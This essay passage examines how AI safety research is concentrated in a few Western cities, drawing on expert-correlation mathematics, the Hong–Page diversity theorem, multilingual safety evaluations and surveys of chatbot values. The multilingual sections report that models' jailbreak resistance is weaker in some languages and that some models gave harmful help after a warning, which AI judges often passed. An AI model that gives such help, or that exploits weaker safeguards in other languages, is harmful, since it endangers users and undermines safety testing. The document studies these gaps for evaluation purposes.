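Averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between experts, so the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ² however many experts join, where σ² is the variance of each expert's error and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can drop very quickly. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts are slightly less informative than two independent ones, and so are two hundred.

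An outsider can help much more than another colleague. Suppose the twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are joined by someone equally accurate whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If all 21 estimates count equally, the variance of their average falls from 0.525 to 0.48, whereas another like-minded expert would leave it at 0.524. Giving the outsider about a third of the total weight would reduce it to 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how much weight the outsider gets, which is a reason to care that the International AI Safety Report's advisers could comment on the report but not write it.

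*Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists high correlations between experts' judgements: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't simply replace ρ in the formula, because two doctors who both make the right diagnosis agree without sharing an error. To measure shared error, researchers need forecasts they can compare with what happened, which is possible for job losses or cyberattacks but not for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

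### Hong and Page's theorem

The table compares equally good experts. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, asked whether a varied group can beat a group whose members are individually better.

They first ran a simulation with 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The aim was to find a point with a high value. Each problem-solver was a program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The programs in a team took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value.

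With steps of up to 12 places, a team of the ten best programs averaged 92.6, and a team of ten programs chosen at random averaged 94.5. The best programs used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The random team's lead grew when Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20 places, and shrank when they doubled the size of the teams. Choosing at random also lost little skill, because the programs were close in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3.

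Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the result. There is a finite set of possible solutions, exactly one of them is best, and everyone ranks them in the same way. The theorem makes four assumptions about the problem-solvers:

1. They never make a solution worse.
2. None of them finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, at least one of them can find an improvement.
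4. One of them has the highest average score, with no ties.

In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers are drawn at random, and the same one can be drawn many times. They proved that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N for which a random team of N₁ outperforms the best N₁ members of a random pool of N. The proof depends on making both numbers large. A large enough random team includes, for every inferior solution, someone who can improve on it, so the team always finds the best solution. In a large enough pool, the top N₁ are all copies of the single best problem-solver, so they get stuck wherever that problem-solver would alone.

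Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thinks this proves almost nothing. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she restates the theorem with a die. Each face stands for one of six problem-solvers, and number one is the best. A random team of fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will include far more than fifty ones, so the "best fifty" will all be copies of number one. The random team therefore has the best problem-solver and the five others, while the "best" team has only the best problem-solver. The theorem depends on having many copies of each problem-solver, so an employer could not apply it to real job applicants.

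Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which holds only if no two solutions are equally good. Hong and Page's version allowed ties, so a problem-solver might move from one solution to another without improving anything. Thompson then reran the simulation with teams as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. Each did worse than the median of 200 random teams, and Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity.

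Others have defended the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values the point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity.

In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) take a position between the two sides. They accept the proof and agree that it depends on diversity, but the proof only shows that suitable numbers exist, which doesn't help someone choose a team of ten. When they repeated the simulation, the random team had all twelve possible steps in nearly half the runs, so it won largely because it could try almost everything. They also point out that no program can be an expert on a circle of random values, because there is no pattern to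 learn.

Reijula and Kuorikoski therefore added a "staircase" of rising values that a program with the right steps could climb. Teams of the best programs now beat random teams when the teams were small and the staircase needed only a few different steps, but random teams did slightly better when the teams were large and the staircase needed many. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) dropped the clones, changed other assumptions, and proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

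The assumption that everyone ranks solutions the same way is the hardest to accept for AI safety. Orembo and the safety institutes disagree about which harms deserve attention, so a team drawn from both might not agree on whether a proposed change was an improvement. Hong and Page also limited their claim to differences in how people approach a problem. They thought it plausible that geography and background influence this, but warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust.

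### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the study of existential risk, a field that covers human extinction and other permanent catastrophes and overlaps heavily with AI safety. At the time, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the Bay Area and that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. People who take this approach want humanity to develop into something beyond human, to create as much well-being as possible, and to put the very long-term future first.

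Cremer and Kemp argue that this outlook affects which dangers researchers see. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. They also say that researchers who regard technological progress as unstoppable seldom ask whether to halt a dangerous technology. Their example is Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommends research into safe AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies, surveys of the public and a wider range of researchers to help decide which risks are worth taking.

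As part of their case, they cite Hong and Page as showing that a diverse group is more accurate even when its members are individually less accurate. The theorem shows only that a diverse team can do better under certain conditions, and it concerns the search for a solution that everyone would recognise as best, so it has no direct bearing on forecasts of extinction. The variance formula supports them better, since it gives a reason to want forecasters who make different mistakes. But it does not show that the public would be accurate enough to help, or that people with different values would also make different factual errors.

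Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the EA Forum, that some senior scholars tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared that criticism would offend the field's main funders. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million in grants concerning AI risks by December 2021.

Several funders replied under the post that they welcomed such criticism. Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to help pay for more of it. Another commenter wrote that anyone who had predicted retaliation did not speak for Open Philanthropy. But one anonymous critic thought that open disagreement would probably end any chance of a job or grant from the movement's organisations.

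Others objected to the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it covered too many subjects and asserted things it should have argued for. Rubi also thought it ignored the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, not settle them. That fairly describes much of the paper, but it also makes the paper weaker evidence that the field has made any particular mistake.

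The funders' assurances and the scholars' fears could both be sincere. People may keep quiet because they expect a punishment that no funder intends, which would make their published views more alike than their private ones. In the formula, fear of a shared funder would raise ρ even if the group's members disagree privately.

### The same course in another city

Moving people apart reduces shared error only if distance changes what they learn, read or feel free to write. A student in Nairobi can take an online course from Berkeley, discuss the same forum posts as students there and apply to the same donor. In the invented example, if the two reviewers from Kano had trained together so closely that they always noticed the same things, they would count as one reviewer, and the chance of missing the chatbot's fault would be 16% instead of 6%.

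The founders of the new safety hub in Beijing borrowed ideas from organisations in Berkeley and London, so some of this copying already happens. Even so, people who take the same course keep what they already knew. Usman, for example, would still know Hausa after taking courses designed in California. Local people are most likely to add something when the hazard shows up in ordinary life, such as in a clinic or a welfare office. But a researcher in Lagos who learned interpretability from the same textbook as one in London will probably look in the same places for a fault deep inside a model.

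People in the same place can also think differently. In 2023, 18 researchers signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), which calls for a wider range of methods, ethical views and disciplines, and more opportunities for people outside the United States and Northern Europe. Seven of the 18 gave Oxford or Cambridge as their institution. The signatories argue mainly that evidence about existential risk is too limited to justify relying on one approach, so the field should use several. They admit that a more varied community would require time and money, have more conflicts and take longer to agree on priorities.

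Some readers of the statement found its idea of diversity selective. One asked which neglected views deserved more attention and which should stay neglected. Another thought the signatories wanted more left-wing environmentalists, not more supporters of Donald Trump. A commenter familiar with the Cambridge centre said that the loudest dissenters in a varied group can crowd out the quieter ones. A panel with members from ten countries could have the same problem if two members did most of the talking.

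### What neighbours gain

Companies control the best evidence about their own models, including unreleased versions and training records. Researchers who know people at a company are more likely to hear which tests would be useful and whom to ask for permission. In the invented example, this contact gives an insider a 30% chance of spotting the hidden fault instead of 5%. But physical distance is only part of the obstacle. A company could give a trusted tester in Nairobi secure remote access to an unreleased model and refuse the same access to a critic across the street in San Francisco. If companies gave more access to distant researchers, clustering would lose some of its advantage.

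Quick exchanges between researchers are harder at a distance. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, but they do mention them at lunch, and a colleague who hears about one may save a month's work. Video calls help, though Nairobi is ten or eleven hours ahead of San Francisco, so one side has to talk very early or very late.

Mentoring also works better when people are near each other, for a similar reason. A beginner can learn a method from a paper, but may need to watch somebody experienced to learn which results to distrust and when to abandon a project. As long as experienced supervisors are scarce and mostly live in a few cities, sending students to them is an efficient way to train more. But students also pick up their supervisors' opinions about which problems matter, so a good mentor may make a student both more capable and more likely to make the same mistakes as everyone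 else in the field.

Clustering may also give safety researchers more influence over companies. Finding a fault prevents harm only if someone with the authority to fix it acts, and an engineer may take a warning more seriously from a friend than from a stranger. The researchers who moved from Oxford into the companies are an example of this influence. But companies also gain influence over researchers, because those who hope to work for a company, or whose friends already do, have a reason to soften their criticism.

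It is difficult to measure how much any of this improves research. Comparing researchers in Berkeley with those elsewhere would exaggerate the benefit, because the people who move to Berkeley tend to be ambitious and productive already. Comparing applicants who won a visa lottery with those who lost would avoid this problem. Counting their papers would still not be enough, because a cluster could double its output by publishing more studies of a hazard it already understood, without making the chatbot in Kano any safer.

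### More hubs, but where?

One compromise is to create more clusters. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post by an advocate of expanding the field, recommends opening shared offices in more cities for new organisations, independent researchers, remote staff and student groups. It argues mainly that this would help recruit mid-career professionals, who often can't move to San Francisco or London because they have families and homes elsewhere. The post also warns that too much concentration encourages groupthink. It says that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both.

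The post raises four objections to its own proposal. People capable of running a good hub could do other valuable work instead. A city without safety researchers has little use for a hub, but may not attract them until it has one. Hubs are expensive, though the post describes money as a minor constraint in this field. Finally, concentration may be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London would do more harm than good, even if it helped those who can't move.

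This last objection has little force if a hub recruits people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, because it then adds reviewers without taking any from the existing clusters. It is more serious if the hub draws experienced researchers away from London, which resembles the swap that raised the risk from 34% to 47%. A hub could limit the damage by recruiting locally and paying for long visits to the established centres, but those visits would make its members think more like their hosts.

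The post suggests Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal, all in North America. Offices there could bring in good engineers who don't want to move, and might develop their own priorities. But an engineer in Denver is no more likely than one in London to notice when a chatbot misunderstands a patient in Kano.

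## Safety tests outside English and outside rich countries

Weaker safety in languages other than English is the easiest to measure of the harms that the field's concentration might cause. A tester can give a model the same request in English and in Swahili and compare the answers. If the Swahili answers are worse and nobody checked them before release, critics of the field have firmer evidence than a list of neglected subjects.

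### Why a pass in English may not hold in Swahili

Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to decline harmful requests by giving it many examples of such requests with suitable answers. Testers then give the model a set of harmful and innocent prompts. Either people or a second AI model grades the answers, and the model's score is the share that are acceptable. The developer may also add filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and have a red team look for faults that the test prompts didn't reveal.

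Each safety step can work less well in another language. If a model picks up Swahili from general training text but sees examples of good refusals mostly in English, it may learn to speak Swahili better than it learns to refuse harmful requests in it. Filters built on English text are also weaker in other languages. According to the position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), safety work in other languages often comes later and relies on translated data, fewer human raters and less red-teaming.

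An overall safety score can hide differences between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 10% in Swahili, and that the test is 98% English and 2% Swahili. The combined rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.2%, which is almost the same as the English rate.

Results may not carry over between countries either, even when they share a language. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa, which might run through mobile money platforms. A test that covers only credit-card fraud would miss this scam, whether the test is in English or Swahili.

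### How far English dominates the research

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention safety researchers give to languages other than English. They searched papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language software. Nearly 300 had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and they dropped 28% of these as off-topic.

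In the remaining papers, researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. The lead of English-only papers grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Part of that increase comes from the growth of the field, since the gap widens as the total rises even if every language keeps the same share. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 leading models. Twenty worked in several languages, but developers had reported safety work in more than one language for only five.

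The search would have missed a study of hate speech in Hindi that never used the word "safety", and companies may run tests they don't report. But a few missing papers could not explain a tenfold gap between English and Chinese. Three of the five authors work for Cohere, which builds multilingual models and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Western dominance doesn't fully explain the focus on English either. In ETO's broad count, American institutions contributed to two and a half times as many safety articles as Chinese ones, not ten times as many. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different papers, but it suggests that many researchers in China also work on English. They have good reason to, since the best-known benchmarks and the conferences are in English. Moving laboratories out of the West would not by itself change that.

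African languages receive even less individual attention. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier reviews for grouping them under "low-resource" languages, meaning those with little digital text for training. Hausa is then grouped with languages that have a few thousand speakers, and a result for Swahili may have to represent the languages of a whole continent.

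### Ten languages and two models

The international network of AI safety institutes ran the most careful comparison of AI models' answers across languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's institute led the test, and every other member except the United States took part. The institutes translated 699 English prompts, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, an Indian language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

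The institutes ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, and native speakers checked the answers. The results list the models only as A and B. Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and more than 80% of the time in every language. Model B averaged 73.7% and scored above 60% in every language.

English generally scored slightly higher than the other languages, and no language trailed it by more than about 10 to 15%, a smaller gap than much of the criticism suggests. The weak spots did not follow national wealth. Resistance to jailbreaking was poorest in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

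In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. For a clinic in Mombasa, the choice of product may therefore matter more than the generally weaker performance of models in Swahili. The clinic can only choose well if somebody publishes the Swahili results for each named product.

An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so the scores do not measure danger alone. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, one model gave a barely comprehensible reply, then switched to English to discuss where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Nonsense was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the better-resourced languages. In several languages, the models also opened with a warning but then gave some of the harmful help.

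The institutes graded one run per language, with few annotators, and call their findings indicative. The results are also older than the paper's date suggests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page about the exercise by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, first appeared in February of that year.

Other researchers have found larger gaps. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee et al., 2026) reports on a test of 3,150 translated prompts in ten languages, based on real attempts to make models misbehave. Open models gave far more unsafe answers in languages with little training data, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models included Alibaba's Qwen as well as Western ones, so having a Chinese developer apparently doesn't guarantee better protection in Asian languages.

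None of these rates comes from the frontier models of late 2026, which may be more fluent and better protected. But in July 2026 the United Nations panel still wrote that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages than in English.

### A weakness in one language is open to everyone

Orembo presents a model's failures in a language as a danger to the people who speak it. This is right for accidents. A Swahili speaker who asks about a fever gets the model's Swahili answer, and the total harm depends on how many people ask and how often the model is wrong.

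Deliberate misuse is different because the person responsible can choose the language. A model available in Swahili in Nairobi is normally available in Swahili in Ohio too. In the invented example, the relevant figure for misuse is therefore closer to the 10% for Swahili than to the combined 1.2%. Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes has a reason to pay for Swahili tests.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for frontier developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) links weaker safeguards in some languages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to serious cyberattacks. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is less direct, because the Forum cites the institutes' joint test, and none of that test's five categories was about weapons of mass destruction.

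Poor fluency limits the danger, because a model that writes nonsense in a language is little use to a weapon-maker working in it. This protection will weaken as models become more fluent, unless their safeguards improve as quickly. A company that runs its own model can also reduce the danger by watching for suspicious accounts and closing them, whatever language they use. The United Nations panel notes that developers of open-weight models, which users can download and alter, have almost no such control.

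On this argument, language coverage is part of the frontier safety agenda that Orembo criticises as too narrow. The argument does not show that the testers must come from any particular place.

### Antibiotics and insecticide

Many language failures involve no malice. Orembo's example of antibiotics mistranslated as insecticides appears to come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), which relays an article from the technology site Rest of World, has "intravenous pesticides" instead. Nigatu and colleagues translate the Tigrinya word back into English as "insecticide", a kind of pesticide.

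Jordan News also changes the study's setting when it refers to AI systems used in Africa. Nigatu and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya, which are both spoken in Ethiopia. Half of the sentences came from a collection of notes given to patients leaving a Boston hospital, and the other half came from World Health Organization pages. A native speaker of each language judged whether the translations kept the meaning and how much clinical risk they carried. A physician who speaks both languages then checked the ratings.

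One note told a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics to continue with oral ones at home. The software consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so the note said the patient had received insecticide and should continue taking it at home. It also translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, and in Amharic it dropped the word "amoxicillin" from an instruction to take 500 milligrams twice a day.

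Overall, 46.6% of the sentences from patients' notes and 38.5% of those from the general health pages came out with the wrong meaning. The researchers chose sentences to show a variety of errors, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Rewording the English with an AI model and translating through Arabic each reduced the number of life-threatening errors, but "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide" both times.

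A test of dangerous capabilities would not reveal that a translation program confuses two nouns in a doctor's note, because such a test measures what a malicious user or an uncontrolled system could do. Testing whether the software declines harmful requests wouldn't reveal it either, because a request to translate the note is innocent. Even an ordinary accuracy score might not, since one wrong noun in a long sentence barely lowers it. To catch the error, someone has to read the translation and know what the patient would do after reading it.

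Nigatu and colleagues rated the risk of each sentence but did not follow any patients, so the study doesn't show that anyone swallowed insecticide. A nurse or relative might well catch such a strange instruction. The missing "amoxicillin" is perhaps more worrying, because the sentence looks almost normal without it.

Four of the six authors listed the University of California, Berkeley, as their institution, so the paper comes largely from one of the cities where the safety field is most concentrated. The team found the error because some members could read Tigrinya, and they did not have to work in Ethiopia to find it.

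### Coverage by outsiders

The joint test is another case of people studying a language from a distance. Members of the institutes' network tested Telugu and Farsi, though neither India nor Iran belongs to the network. Canada's institute handled Cantonese. If governments can find speakers among their own staff and residents, a region's languages can be tested even if the region is not represented.

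The Cantonese work illustrates one of the limits to this. The Canadian team wrote its prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the model had no infringement to refuse, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. Canada's institute reasonably served people in Canada, but a hospital or school in Hong Kong might have wanted different questions.

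The institutes also chose from languages in which they had fluent staff. Swahili, the language of a member country, was the only language of African origin on the list, which left out Hausa and Amharic. Membership in the network probably helps a country get its language tested, but it isn't necessary, since the list included Telugu and Farsi, which are spoken mainly outside member countries.

Translating safety tests is the cheapest way to cover more languages, but also the least reliable. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt names, places and cultural references to each language. Some of their own Telugu prompts were still about Japanese people and addresses. Machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy correction because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin.

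Researchers have only begun to compare translated tests with tests adapted to a local setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) aims to measure the effect of "transcreation", or rewriting a prompt for another setting instead of only translating it, in tests about national security and public safety. A more direct comparison would give the same budget to two groups of Nigerian testers, one adapting a list of harms drawn up in London and the other drawing up its own. If both groups found much the same faults, an institution in London could keep its list and hire local testers to adapt it. If the second group found serious faults in categories missing from the London list, the choice of what to test would matter as well as the language.

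### AI judges

No institute will ever hire testers for all of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The obvious answer is to have AI models do more of the work, and researchers are already trying to improve automatic translation of safety tests, as in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026).

In the joint test, an AI judge graded every answer before people did. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and English, the disagreement was 5% or less. The most common cause was answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained the requirements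 for the sample. The judge passed the answer as factual, while the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

Errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is. Evidence of them may also go out of date sooner than the rest, because the institutes chose their judge partly for its low cost and AI models have improved greatly since then. A better judge would still need checking against people who know the language, but they might have to grade only a few hundred answers per language instead of many thousands, which would make wide coverage much cheaper. But a judge can grade only the answers it is given, so it can't detect unsafe answers about mobile money scams if nobody has included those scams in the tests.

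### Who can make a test count

Olofsson (2026) argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that adding more data to a model is not the same as including communities. This is hard to dispute as a claim about fairness, but it needs support as a claim about safety, because a Tigrinya speaker employed by a California company could have corrected "insecticide" without any change in who runs the company.

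Systems already in use provide better evidence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for independent audits of deployed AI across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in ten years, and no full published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's employer, Eticas, would gain from more demand for audits, but the cases they describe are informative.

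In one Latin American country, Eticas audited a system that scores 3.9 million children for their risk of mistreatment or neglect. The auditors found that in practice it detected poverty, and that it often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been released. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access.

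Two Argentine organisations had more success when they challenged Buenos Aires's facial recognition system in court, and the court ordered technical examinations. The law allowed officials to use the system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but the examinations showed that they had searched for more than 15,000 others. The system was declared unconstitutional. A competent foreign expert could have seen the faults, but forcing the examinations required standing in an Argentine court. The case supports Orembo's emphasis on local institutions more directly than the language results do, though its success also depended on a functioning court.

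Local developers may also have an advantage. The United Nations panel mentions an assistant in a national health app that sorted patients by need with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is a single comparison, and the difference could come from better data rather than local leadership.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think money is a bigger obstacle than expertise. Development banks and philanthropic donors pay for much of the AI that poorer countries use, and they could refuse to fund a system unless an independent auditor tests it and publishes the result. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients are deteriorating. The audit, published in 2021, found gaps in the protection of patients' data. A bank in Washington can make audits a condition of funding without moving any safety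 research out of the West, as long as the auditors it pays can read the patients' language and are free to test for harms the bank did not list.

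## Whose values AI systems are trained to follow

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Swahili fails by its developer's own standard. Oladimeji's complaint about values would apply even to a chatbot that spoke perfect Swahili or Yoruba and did exactly what its developer intended. If such a chatbot counts as misaligned, the field's concentration is part of a problem that safety researchers already work on.

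The complaint combines the problem of control, which is getting a system to do what somebody intends, with the problem of choice, which is deciding whose intentions count when people disagree. A developer can solve either without solving the other. A model may reliably follow principles that most of its users reject, or a company may choose principles that everyone likes but fail to train its model to follow them.

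### How values get into a chatbot

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Decisions at four stages affect which reply the user gets.

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text. If most of the condolences in that text come from English-language advice columns, the model will tend to write like an advice columnist. In June 2026, The Economist put a survey of values to 25 leading models. According to the Italian news site Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the only model tested whose answers fell outside the more tolerant and individualist half of the results was Talkie, which was trained only on text published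 before 1931. This suggests that the training text matters, but Talkie may also differ from commercial chatbots in its later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. A rule against presuming a user's religion would favour the secular condolence, even if the person who wrote the rule considered it neutral. Governments can impose principles as well. Chinese companies have to follow content rules on some political topics, but *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that the effect varies. Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing firm Vals AI. For example, when asked whether China violates human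 rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes.

Further training is then guided by ratings, which come from people or from another AI model that applies the written principles. Where the human raters live may matter less than one would expect, because they work from instructions. A rater in Nairobi who is told to mark down any answer that mentions God will do so, even if he or she would want to hear such an answer after a death. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters often follow narrow specifications from technology companies. A company could therefore hire all its raters in the Global South and still train its model on rules written in San Francisco.

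Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained at least one answer that reflected traditional values. A religious rater would seldom have had a religious condolence to pick. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model for four responses representing diverse values.

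Finally, the developer decides which version to release, what standing instructions to give it and which requests it should refuse. If the raters split evenly between the two condolences, someone at the company still has to choose the default.

### The PRISM experiment

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset in late 2023 to find out how much depends on who does the rating. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform and paid them £9 an hour. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects of their own choosing, including some that people in their community disagree about. They scored each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The dataset contains 8,011 rated conversations.

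The ranking of the models changed from region to region. Mistral-7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. Some of this is probably chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed a good deal about the top ten models. The rankings also don't show that values caused the differences. People gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals, though these and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

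Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than the models mixed groups chose. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to do slightly better than mixed groups for the population on average, but left non-white participants worse off. No model was a majority favourite. Americans preferred the most popular one only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others.

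PRISM's sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and the models it used are now obsolete. It is stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters than it is of what people in any particular country want.

### Current models and national surveys

Most later researchers have compared models' answers with people's answers to large opinion surveys. Many use the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. Researchers often plot its results on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal freedom and tolerance.

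Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, used these axes but asked about chatbot replies instead of opinions. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. Preferences varied widely along both axes in every country. The English replies of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The models leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

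The Economist's newer test had similar results. Il Post reports that the models were often more secular, and more concerned with civil rights and the environment, than the average person in every country surveyed. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, went further in this direction than even Sweden. None came close to the typical values of Latin America or Africa.

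Qwen's position is some evidence against the claim that concentration in the West is to blame, because its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. Chinese developers may use much of the same English text and similar rating methods as Western developers, in which case the lean would come more from these than from where the developer is based.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. On a closeness scale from 0 to 1, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.09. On a ten-point question, that gap would put the models about nine-tenths of a point further from the average Bulgarian than from the average Swede.

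Differences within the population were smaller. The models were closer to people who lived comfortably on their income than to those who struggled most, by 0.04, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians, by about 0.05. The gaps between countries barely changed when the researchers adjusted for income, education, religion and similar characteristics.

The choice of model affected scores more than either country or religion did. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for the lowest model to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so a high score may reflect caution more than shared values.

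Users could try to correct the lean by telling the chatbot where they live. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 countries, including Egypt, Kenya, India and China. It measured the distance between a model's answer and the spread of answers in each country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a typical answer scores above 0 wherever people disagree.

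| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance when told the user's country | Distance when asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country closed only 2% of the distance, while asking it to predict a local person's answer closed 21%. So the model can describe other people's values better than its ordinary replies suggest. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should use that ability unasked, since a Kenyan user may not want the average Kenyan's opinion.

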